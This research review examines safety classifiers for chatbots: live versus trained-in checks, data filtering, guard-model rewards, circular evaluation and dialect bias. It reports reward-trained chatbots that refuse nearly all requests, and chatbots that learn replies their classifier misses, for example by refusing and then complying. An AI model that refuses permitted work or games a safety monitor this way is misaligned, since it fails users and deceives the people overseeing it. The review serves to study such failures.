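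Tags for conversational style had similar effects. The flagged share was 3.8% with the tag "calm" and 81.4% with "hostile". But "calm" didn't help when people tried to provoke the chatbot. On the 180 adversarial conversations described earlier, people judged 60.0% of the replies acceptable with "calm" and 62.2% without a tag.

The researchers then added safety tags to a much larger chatbot, but only during fine-tuning. The classifier flagged 8.0% of its replies to Reddit messages, down only slightly from 10.0%. Tags may need to be present from the start of training to have much effect.

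### The same classifier in training and in live use

The clearest comparison between training safety into a chatbot and checking its messages live used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues tested two versions. They fine-tuned one on replies replaced according to a classifier's labels, and left the other unchanged but ran the same classifier live. Both versions changed the subject to avoid an unsafe reply. They repeated the comparison with a "semi-supervised" classifier, trained partly on machine-made labels. People judged the replies to the same 180 adversarial conversations.

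| Classifier | Role | Acceptable replies | Replies that most people would find unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Standard | Baked in | 75.6% | 7.8% |
| Standard | Live | 87.2% | 3.3% |
| Semi-supervised | Baked in | 78.3% | 9.4% |
| Semi-supervised | Live | 83.9% | 3.3% |

The last column rests on the judges' guesses about how the population would react.

With the standard classifier, 44 of the 180 replies were unacceptable when its labels were baked in and 23 when it ran live. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With the semi-supervised classifier, the counts were 39 and 29, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The difference for the semi-supervised classifier was clearer in serious failures, where judges thought most people would find 17 replies unsafe with baked-in safety and 6 with the live check.

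In ordinary conversations, the live standard classifier changed the subject in 2.6% of replies, while the chatbot with its labels baked in almost never did. Some of the live classifier's lead may have come from changing the subject more often. The semi-supervised pair makes a fairer comparison because the two versions changed the subject at similar rates, 0.3% for the live version and 0.5% for the baked-in one. There, the live version led by only 5.6 points.

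### Why the live check won

A live classifier can stop an unsafe reply after the chatbot has written it, but nothing checks a baked-in chatbot's reply before the user reads it.

The classifier had also learned from thousands of adversarial messages, but the chatbot received only the classifier's labels for the conversations used in its training. If subtle insults were rare in those conversations, the chatbot had few chances to learn how to respond to them, even if the classifier could recognise them.

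The chatbot may also have learned to change the subject in response to Reddit's rough style more than to offensive content. The version with the standard classifier's labels baked in changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies to Reddit messages, about twice the share of Reddit exchanges that the researchers had removed as unsafe in the deletion experiment. In ordinary conversations it almost never changed the subject. The adversarial conversations often looked like ordinary chat, with the provocation hidden in a polite question, so style would have been of little use in recognizing them.

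A later test fits this explanation. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) tested how the same systems responded to 180 comments from the Wikipedia toxicity dataset, none of which were written to provoke a chatbot.

| System | Acceptable replies to Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 67.8% |
| Standard classifier, baked in | 99.4% |
| Standard classifier, live | 98.3% |
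| Semi-supervised classifier, baked in | 100.0% |
| Semi-supervised classifier, live | 97.8% |

The baked-in systems did slightly better on these comments, but the largest gap was four replies. Baked-in safety was enough here and did worse only when people tried to provoke the chatbot.

The adversarial test doesn't seem to have favoured either design, because its conversations came in equal numbers from attacks on six chatbots, including both live systems and both baked-in ones. The live systems also gave a smaller share of unsafe replies during the attacks themselves, when workers could adapt their approach. With the standard classifier, 9.9% of replies were unsafe when it ran live and 19.3% when its labels were baked in, compared with 29.4% with no classifier. With the semi-supervised classifier, the figures were 10.9% live and 24.2% baked in. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking systems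 by these figures, because the workers' skill and experience varied during the collection.

These experiments don't show which method is better for a current chatbot. BlenderBot was small by today's standards, and its only safe response was an abrupt change of subject, whereas current chatbots can explain a refusal or answer the harmless part of a request. The judges were also looking for offensive remarks, not instructions for making a weapon. A large chatbot may now recognize a disguised request better than the small classifier used with it, which could reverse the result. Researchers would need to test the same classifier in both roles with a current chatbot and compare the two systems when they refuse harmless messages at the same rate.

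### Filtering and rewriting since 2025

Developers still delete flagged text, especially before pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of web text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content and unnecessary personal data. For the rest, the model's developers further trained a separate copy of it on safety principles, then combined what that copy had learned with the abilities of a more general copy.

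The labels behind such filters contain many errors. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents HarmFormer, a web page classifier trained on labels written by a language model. It reached an F1 of 85% on its own test set. The researchers had left out many safe pages to balance the data, so the classifier's precision would be lower on the real web.

Those false alarms can affect some groups more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented in the data. A chatbot trained on the filtered data has fewer examples of how people in those groups write, or of how others write about them without hostility.

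The closest modern counterpart to the 2020 comparison of deletion and replacement comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score, so that fewer unsafe texts would slip through. Then they used the scores to create several kinds of training data:

- **Rewritten text.** A language model rewrote texts with scores from 1 to 3, adding context. One web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
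- **Refusals.** Texts with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons.
- **Moral education.** The refusals became articles explaining why such requests cause harm.
- **Tags.** Software inserted a special warning token at random places in unsafe text.

The researchers used this data to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, all of the models resisted harmful requests about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

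| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Tags added as well | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never been trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it, a weakness Xu and colleagues also saw in deletion. Filtering also removed a lot of harmless information, which may have contributed. Each later row adds data to the one before, so the table doesn't show how well refusals or moral education would work alone.

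Software uses these tags to filter the model's possible continuations, rather than to ask for "safe" replies as in 2020. At each step, it considers several continuations, discards the half that the model estimates are most likely to be followed by the warning token, and chooses the most probable of the rest. As in 2020, the timing of the tags mattered. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

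*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models benefited in ordinary use from safety data added at the very start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

Filtering training data seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats left models without the unwanted knowledge, and that the effect resisted later tampering. Filtering gave no such lasting protection against toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. This is probably because helping with a biological weapon requires specialised facts, which a model can't easily reconstruct, while an insult needs only ordinary words.

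Tests on image generators also suggest that deleting flagged data has limits. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models still produced some unsafe images even when the filter had removed every flagged image from their training data. Later fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe images from one such model by 9.4 percentage points. Chatbots may behave differently, but in Maini and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics also made text models less safe.

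### A classifier's verdict as a reward

Safety rewards became common before the current guard models. In 2024, for example, OpenAI described rule-based rewards, in which a language model checked each reply against short written rules and the results counted towards the reward. Developers can now use a guard model to judge the replies.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards for Qwen3-4B, a chatbot with 4 billion parameters that can write out its reasoning before it answers. With x as the user's prompt, t as the reasoning and y as the answer, the guard-only reward is

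r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard model labels both t and y safe, and 0 otherwise.

A "controversial" label earns nothing. Since this reward ignores helpfulness, the chatbot can earn 1 every time by refusing everything. The hybrid reward therefore adds a second model, WorldPM, which gives each answer a helpfulness score W:

- r = min(−10, W) if the guard model labels the reasoning or the answer unsafe;
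- r = min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal;
- r = W in all other cases.

Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick people into revealing their passwords. A convincing email might have W = 3, but the guard model labels it unsafe, so it gets a reward of −10. A flat refusal with W = −1 gets −5. An explanation of how to recognise such emails, with W = 2, gets 2. These rewards train the chatbot to prefer a refusal to harmful help, and a safe, useful answer to either.

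The Qwen team had the chatbot write eight answers to each of many harmful prompts, then dropped the prompts for which all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe. Safe answers score 1 and unsafe answers score 0, and training makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt. If two of the eight answers are safe, the average is 0.25, so those two become more likely. If all eight get the same score, none is above or below average, so the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt.

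The table shows the results when the chatbot answered without written reasoning. Two models other than the guard model judged safety.

| Training | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Win rate on a general chat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety reward | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

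The guard-only chatbot learned to refuse almost everything, much as the 2020 chatbot had learned to change the subject. The test contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the Qwen team doesn't specify which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the chatbot refused about 2,135, including at least 135 of the harmless prompts. If it covers only the harmless prompts, the chatbot refused about 203 of the 210.

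The hybrid reward raised safety substantially without this drawback. However, when the chatbot wrote out its reasoning, its score fell from 55.9% to 51.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 65.6% to 63.5% on competition mathematics. The two judges' safety scores for the hybrid chatbot also differed by more than 11 points, so the size of the safety improvement is uncertain.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a different method to discourage needless refusals. It rewards the model for safety on harmful prompts and for completing the task on harmless and ambiguous ones. The ambiguous prompts are meant to reduce refusals of requests that only look dangerous. The paper reports that separate rewards balanced safety and refusals better than using a single preference score for every prompt.

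The Qwen team's comparison doesn't include the original chatbot with a guard model checking its replies live, so it doesn't show whether the guard model works better as a training reward than as a live check.

### Inside the chatbot or beside it

Xu and colleagues give several reasons for training the chatbot itself to be safe. A single model is easier to share and needs less computation than a chatbot with a separate classifier. If both are released openly, anyone who downloads them can switch off the classifier. They also argue that a chatbot should eventually understand for itself when what it says is unsafe.

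The argument that a classifier can be removed is strongest for models that anyone can download, because users of a hosted service can't access the software that runs the classifier to switch it off. Safety trained into a downloadable model can also be lost. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests against the conventionally trained model, even though the fine-tuning wasn't meant to make it unsafe. Their safety-pretrained models remained much safer. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that adding knowledge a model never acquired is even harder than undoing safety pretraining.

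The main advantage of a separate classifier is that the operator can improve it without changing the chatbot. In the 2020 tests, a better live classifier alone raised BlenderBot's share of acceptable replies from 87.2% to 94.4%. To get a similar improvement from baked-in safety, the researchers would have had to relabel the training data, fine-tune the chatbot again and check that it could still hold a conversation.

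If a live classifier wrongly blocks questions about breast cancer, the operator can stop the refusals by replacing it. But if a chatbot has learned from the classifier's labels to avoid the subject, it will keep doing so after the classifier is replaced, until the developer corrects the labels and retrains the chatbot.

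## When a chatbot is trained against a classifier's score

A chatbot that learns from a classifier's labels also learns the classifier's errors. The classifier labels replies, the developer uses the labels to choose which replies to keep or reward, and the trained chatbot writes new replies for the classifier to label. In each round of this feedback loop, the chatbot keeps producing unsafe replies that the classifier can't detect and stops producing some of the safe replies that the classifier wrongly flags.

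### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000 replies, of which 200 are unsafe. The developer deletes the replies that the classifier flags and trains a chatbot on the rest. Of the unsafe replies, 150 are of a kind that the classifier catches 90% of the time, such as plain insults, and 50 are of a kind that it never catches, such as polite but dangerous advice. The classifier also flags 2% of the 800 safe replies.

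| | Before | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, visible to the classifier | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Unsafe, invisible to the classifier | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Safe | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| Total | 1,000 | 151 | 849 |

The filter reduces the share of unsafe replies from 20% to 7.7% (65 of 849). But the classifier flags none of these 849 replies, and unsafe replies of the kind it can't detect now make up 77% of the unsafe ones, up from 25%.

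A second round achieves much less. If the trained chatbot writes 1,000 new replies in the same proportions and the classifier's error rates stay the same, filtering them lowers the unsafe share only to 6.3%, and 97% of the remaining unsafe replies are invisible to the classifier. The flags also become less reliable because few visible unsafe replies are left to catch. More than half of the second round's roughly 34 flags are false alarms, compared with 16 of 151 in the first.

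Reinforcement learning can make a chatbot more likely to write unsafe replies that the classifier misses. Suppose the chatbot writes eight replies to a prompt, of which four are flagged, three are safe, and one is unsafe but not flagged. The flagged replies get a reward of 0 and the other four get 1, so training makes all four more likely. If the chatbot stopped writing the flagged kind and kept the others in proportion, the missed kind would rise from one reply in eight to one in four. The chatbot can also find new kinds of unsafe reply that the classifier misses and that appear in no stored conversation.

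### Circular evaluation

In the example, the classifier flagged 15.1% of the replies before filtering and 0% of those left after filtering. A developer who measured safety with the same classifier would conclude that the problem was gone. This is circular evaluation, in which the same classifier is used to shape a system and to evaluate it.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues had people judge their two-stage systems, which pair a chatbot with a safety classifier, because a system scored by its own classifier "will appear to be perfect". They added that if a different classifier does the scoring, much of the result depends on how similar the two classifiers are. But they considered classifier scores reasonable for chatbots that run without a classifier.

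Those scores can also mislead when a classifier has shaped the training data. The researchers had built safety into BlenderBot in two ways, by fine-tuning the finished chatbot and by training a new one from scratch.

| Chatbot | Replies to Reddit messages that a classifier flagged | Replies to provocation that people found acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| Baked in by fine-tuning | 0.9% | 75.6% |
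| Baked in from scratch | 0.1% | 68.3% |

The classifier flagged the chatbot trained from scratch a ninth as often as the fine-tuned one, but people found fewer of its replies acceptable. The difference in human ratings is 13 replies out of 180, which could be due to chance. The classifier results and human ratings also come from different prompts. On Reddit messages, the chatbot trained from scratch changed the subject 97.2% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to flag.

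The simplest remedy is to evaluate with a classifier that was not used in training. The Qwen team did this in its reward experiment, but the two classifiers it used, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, gave different results. Before training, Qwen3-235B labeled 52.5% of the replies unsafe and WildGuard labeled 35.3% unsafe. After training with the hybrid reward, which also counts helpfulness, the figures were 13.5% for Qwen3-235B and 1.9% for WildGuard. WildGuard therefore did not flag at least 33% of the replies that Qwen3-235B labeled unsafe before training, and at least 86% afterwards.

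The worked example shows that pattern, although WildGuard wasn't the classifier that set the reward. Guard models may share weaknesses, so training against one could also lead to unsafe replies that another misses. Alternatively, Qwen3-235B may apply a stricter policy, and the remaining replies may be borderline. Qwen3-235B also isn't fully independent of the guard model, because a version of it helped label that model's training data, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The two may therefore miss some of the same replies.

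Different classifiers can miss many of the same harmful replies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful replies with high confidence. WildGuard confidently passed 16 of the same 30, and Llama Guard 3 passed 15. If the classifiers' errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about 3. A second classifier therefore catches some of the replies the first one misses, but far fewer than its own error rate suggests.

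### Classifier scores and human ratings after detoxification

Human raters can find errors that several classifiers share. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared human ratings with Perspective API scores before and after they made a language model less toxic. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and continued a given text instead of holding a conversation. They tested three methods, alone and together:

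- **Filter the training data.** They removed web pages with Perspective scores above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the pages.
- **Filter the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate BERT-based classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score.
- **Steer the model.** While the model wrote, software adjusted its activations to lower the toxicity score of a small classifier that read them.

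The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt had a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

The training filter's score is partly circular, because Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to select the training data and to score the result. For the output filter, they used a different classifier to avoid this.

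At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. Average human and Perspective scores fell together, which confirmed that the methods worked. But of the continuations that still scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these high scores were false alarms, as in the second round of the worked example.

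Many of the false alarms came from the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 with the strictest training filter. A developer who kept training to lower the Perspective score could end up mainly removing mentions of gay people. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the score further would make the text any less toxic to readers.

Human rating has its own limits. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. The researchers also had to select extra high-scoring continuations, because a random sample from a detoxified model would have contained very few. Selecting high-scoring text helps find false alarms but not misses, which have low scores. To find misses, people have to read text that the classifier scores as safe, and they have to read more of it as the model becomes safer. Reading toxic text is also distressing, and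 some annotators chose not to do it.

### Lost dialects and topics

A classifier's false alarms can also limit what a model can write. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The strictest training filter raised the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to roughly that of a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Loss rose by 7% on the web pages that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 34% on the most toxic ones.

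Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but its loss then rose more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

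For an output filter, the loss can stay low even when a topic disappears. If the filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, the loss per token can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. A filter that rejected 99% of 100-token texts could therefore add at most 0.046 to a loss of about 2.4. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every mention of female actors. It would barely affect the loss, so a developer also has to check which topics the filter removes.

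A separate team tested whether detoxified models could continue text in each dialect (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*). They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One method fine-tuned the model on comments labelled non-toxic. The other three left its weights unchanged and used the labels during generation, by adjusting the model's activations, combining it with a second language model, or returning the least toxic of ten continuations.

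The team first measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Adjusting the activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. With every method, stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, perplexity was about 3 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of the method that uses a second model, which is an extreme case, it was almost 400 times as high.

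They then gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2, without knowing which was which. All four methods produced less toxic text, but its fluency, style and especially relevance to the topic were consistently worse for prompts in African American English. Part of the general loss in quality probably came from training on website comments and testing on tweets. That difference is less likely to explain the gap between dialects, because the tweets in the two sets had the same meaning.

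The team traced the problem to biased labels. A model that is fine-tuned on text a biased classifier labels safe, or steered by that classifier, avoids a dialect along with the abuse. People may then have to change how they write to get a sensible answer from the model. The paper also reports that Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

To improve the labels, Xu, Pathak and colleagues suggest changing the annotation procedure, but this can make labels more expensive. Methods for training fair models on biased labels were still far from perfect in 2021. Automatic measurements also may not show whether a remedy worked. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their filtered model with tweets, Perspective classified a continuation as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters' average toxicity scores were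 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference was within the margin of error, so the apparent difference between dialects probably came from the classifier.

Crowdworkers may not know the dialect either, so they may judge its fluency poorly. Both studies used older language models and classifiers, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

### Refusal as the easiest way to a high score

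In reinforcement learning, a classifier's false alarms push the chatbot toward refusing. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags 2% of safe, detailed answers but no refusals, and the reward is 1 for an unflagged response and 0 for a flagged one. A safe, detailed answer then gets an average reward of 0.98, while a refusal gets 1.

The Qwen team trained a chatbot with the guard model's verdict as the only reward, and it learned to refuse almost everything. Even when the chatbot reasoned before answering, its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 95.2%. All the training prompts were harmful, so the chatbot was never penalized for refusing a harmless request.

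The hybrid reward also prevented this when the chatbot used reasoning. The refusal rate was 6.2%, and the chatbot's win rate on a general chat test rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

This remedy introduces new classifier errors. The same guard model identifies refusals, and on one public test only 83.3% of the replies it labelled as refusals actually were. A reply that declines one part of a request and helps with the rest could therefore be penalized as a flat refusal. The helpfulness model can also be wrong, and a chatbot trained against its score may learn to write answers that only look helpful.

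Lee and colleagues tested a helpfulness reward with Jev by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open chatbot from Meta, on a mixture of harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm or, in another version, a yes/no verdict. On all other prompts, the reward was higher if the chatbot didn't refuse, and one version also rewarded helpfulness. They trained each version twice, so the table gives two figures.

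| Reward | Harmful requests that succeeded | Difficult harmless requests refused | Win rate against the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% by definition |
| Probability | 4.0% and 15.3% | 25.6% and 15.7% | 22.7% and 34.1% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7% and 3.3% | 42.8% and 22.9% | 59.4% and 53.2% |
| Yes/no verdict | 16.3% and 16.7% | 9.0% and 24.0% | 27.5% and 33.9% |

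The helpfulness reward made answers better than the original chatbot's without making harmful requests more likely to succeed. It didn't reliably prevent needless refusals, as the two very different figures in the third row suggest. Results were worse on Qwen2.5-7B, a similar chatbot from Alibaba. Its refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 17.9% to 70.2% in one run and to 26.6% in the other, and its win rate stayed below 50%.

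*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and should refuse the risky ones. These models can exploit a safety reward by refusing harmless questions, falling back on a fixed template, or inventing details of the image to justify a decision. A classifier that checks only whether the model answered or refused would reward a correct refusal even if the model justified it with something that isn't in the picture.

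### Whether the missed harm grows or only its share

In the worked example, invisible unsafe replies rise from 25% to 77% of all unsafe replies, mostly because the filter removed the others. Reinforcement learning could do something worse, which is to increase their number. To measure the two effects separately, Lee and colleagues counted the unsafe replies that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. They divided this count by all unsafe replies to get the share, and by all replies to harmful prompts to get the amount. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which were not used in the reward, labelled which replies were unsafe.

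When the reward was the probability given by the classifier Jev, the number of unsafe replies that Jev missed fell in all 11 training runs, according to Qwen3Guard, and fell significantly in 7. In the main Llama run, these missed replies fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. But their share of all unsafe replies rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, which covered the 11 runs under four definitions of an unsafe reply. The chatbot was becoming safer, but the harm Jev missed fell more slowly than the harm it caught.

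With a yes/no reward from the same classifier, the amount rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. This reward gives the full reward to any reply with a probability of harm below 0.5, so a reply at 0.45 gets as much as one at 0.01, and training does not push the chatbot toward the lower probability. In 92% of the groups of eight replies to a harmful prompt, all eight got the same yes/no reward, so the chatbot learned nothing from them. With the probability reward, this happened in 70–75% of groups.

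Ordinary safety tests would not have revealed the problem, because the yes/no reward cut the success rate of harmful requests from 28.7% to about 16% in the table above, which looks like a clear improvement.

A probability reward doesn't guarantee a good result either. When WildGuard's probability replaced Jev's as the reward, confidently passed harm, as measured by gpt-oss-120b, rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the replies behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe and showed no increase, so a developer using it as the only outside check would have missed the change.

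It isn't clear how much of this missed harm is real. Two people read 200 replies from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. Among the replies that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, they judged 13.3% harmful (confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The outside models had therefore overestimated the missed harm seven- to ninefold. The two people also disagreed often (kappa 0.21) and never both judged a reply harmful that Jev had confidently passed, so much of what Jev missed may be borderline. Nobody audited the runs with the yes/no reward or with WildGuard, so it isn't known whether people would see an increase there.

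### Adding a second classifier to the reward

A developer can also try to shrink the blind spot by having several classifiers, called an ensemble, set the reward. In the worked example, suppose a second classifier checks the 849 kept replies, catches 90% of the visible unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If it also catches half of the invisible unsafe replies, the unsafe share falls from 7.7% to 3.3%. If it misses all the invisible ones, the share falls only to 6.3%.

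Classifiers with different tasks are more likely to complement each other. In 2020, Xu and colleagues combined their safety classifier with one for sensitive topics. The safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of messages about those topics, so the two mostly detected different things. When BlenderBot was used live with the safety classifier, 87.2% of replies to provocation were acceptable, compared with 73.3% with the topic classifier and 92.2% with both. Adding the topic classifier to their best safety classifier raised the share of acceptable replies from 94.4% to 96.6%, but also raised the share of interrupted replies in ordinary conversations from 0.3% to 4.8%.

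These tests were of live classifiers, and an ensemble used in training did less well. When Jev was less than 93% confident about a reply, Lee and colleagues sent the reply to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and used its label as the reward. Among these uncertain replies in the human audit, GPT-4o mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful ones but also 58.1% of the harmless ones. The Llama chatbots trained this way refused more harmless requests and were not clearly safer.

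This arrangement can't correct the first model's confident mistakes, because the second model never receives those replies. Sending it every reply would have helped little. People judged 10 of the replies that Jev confidently passed to be harmful, and GPT-4o mini caught none of them when the researchers asked it afterwards. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. The sample is small and the labels are disputed, but a more capable judge isn't enough by itself to catch these mistakes.

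### Retraining the classifier on the new chatbot's replies

Another remedy is to update the classifier as the chatbot changes. The developer collects replies from the newly trained chatbot, has people label them, retrains the classifier and then trains the chatbot again. Xu and colleagues trained their best safety classifier in a similar way, using conversations in which people had provoked the researchers' chatbots.

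Human reviewers have to read replies that the classifier passed, because its misses are among them. These misses are easy to find in the worked example, where about 8 of every 100 kept replies are unsafe. They are much harder to find when the chatbot is already fairly safe. Lee and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the replies that both Jev and Qwen3Guard considered safe were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 of them to find one harmful reply.

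*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates part of the search. One model learns to exploit a fixed reward model, while a second learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. The paper reports less flattery, fewer needlessly long answers and less cheating on programming tasks, with equal or better task performance. It didn't test safety classifiers. For those, people would still have to determine which high-scoring replies are harmful, and the audit of Jev suggests that they may not agree.

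A new version of a classifier may have the same weaknesses as the old one. Jev's developer released an update during the study, and the researchers ran it on the same 267 harmful replies. The old version had confidently passed 30 of them and the new one passed 29. The check cost $0.14 for all 4,324 test items, so a developer can afford to repeat it after every update. But a fixed set of old replies can't reveal weaknesses that show up only in what the chatbot writes during training, so the developer also has to examine those replies.

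## When a classifier learns from its own decisions

In a second feedback loop, a classifier's verdicts affect the training data for its next version, either by serving as labels or by determining which messages people label. This can happen even if the chatbot never changes. If the first version misses some kind of abuse, examples of it may never reach the next version's training data, or may enter it labeled "safe".

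### Labels that the classifier writes itself

Labelling messages by hand is slow, so a developer usually has far more messages than labels. In self-labelling, the developer trains a classifier on the labelled messages, uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, and trains a new classifier on both sets. Xu and colleagues did this in 2020 with Reddit comments and conversations between crowdworkers. They also used the resulting "semi-supervised" classifier to compare live and baked-in safety. The table compares its F1 on unsafe messages with that of a classifier of the same size (622 million parameters) trained without the extra data.

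| Test messages | Without self-labelled data | With self-labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 84.8% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial messages from 2019 | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| Provoked conversations from 2020 | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| Average | 81.6% | 79.9% |

Most of the loss came from the adversarial messages, which crowdworkers had written to look harmless. The labelling classifier still made errors on such messages, so it probably marked some subtle abuse on Reddit as "safe", and the new classifier learned from those labels.

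The self-labelled classifier also did no better than the base classifier as a live filter in the BlenderBot test, where 83.9% of replies were acceptable with the self-labelled classifier and 87.2% with the base classifier. The base classifier was a smaller model, so the difference can't be attributed to self-labelling alone.

A classifier trained on its own labels can still learn new signs of abuse when they appear beside familiar ones. Suppose a new slang insult occurs in 100 comments, and 60 of them also contain insults that the classifier already detects. It labels those 60 unsafe and the other 40 safe. The next classifier can learn from these labels that the slang word usually appears in abuse, and may then flag the other 40. But if 100 comments contain polite, dangerous advice with no familiar sign of harm, the classifier labels all of them safe, and the next one trains on 100 wrong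 labels. Learning from words that appear together can also increase false alarms on the names of groups that often appear beside insults.

Labels are more useful if the labeller has an advantage, such as more time, over the model that learns from them. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had a language model label examples after reasoning at length, then trained it to give those labels as quick one-word verdicts. After five rounds, it performed almost as well as a model trained on the correct labels.

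*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that repeated self-training can make a model's performance collapse. The model learned from its own most common answers to mathematics problems, so training rewarded agreement even when the shared answer was wrong. Taking the labels from a fixed earlier version made training much more stable and worked about as well. A developer of safety classifiers could do the same, but a fixed labeller still passes on its original errors.

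Another approach uses a rule that doesn't come from the classifier's own verdicts, that sentences with the same meaning should get the same score. Guard models often break this rule, and a slight rewording can change "safe" to "unsafe". In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), researchers generated paraphrases of chatbot replies, kept those with the same meaning, and trained guard models to score them consistently, without new human labels. Verdicts changed much less often between paraphrases, and accuracy on a standard safety test improved on average. However, if a guard model wrongly passes every paraphrase of a reply, this training doesn't correct the error, because the scores are already consistent.

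### Letting another model correct the labels

Developers of recent guard models also have other models revise their training labels. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for businesses, a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels before training. Most of the changes removed false alarms. The Qwen team first trained models on each half of its data to label the other half, then added a similar revision step called label distillation. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* credits label distillation with reducing annotation errors.

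The number of changed labels doesn't show how many of the changes were right. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a more useful count for 1,420 cases in which its guard model disagreed with the label in a public test. By the developers' own judgement, the label was wrong in 731 cases, the model was wrong in 648, and 41 were controversial. Replacing all the disputed labels with the model's verdicts would therefore have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

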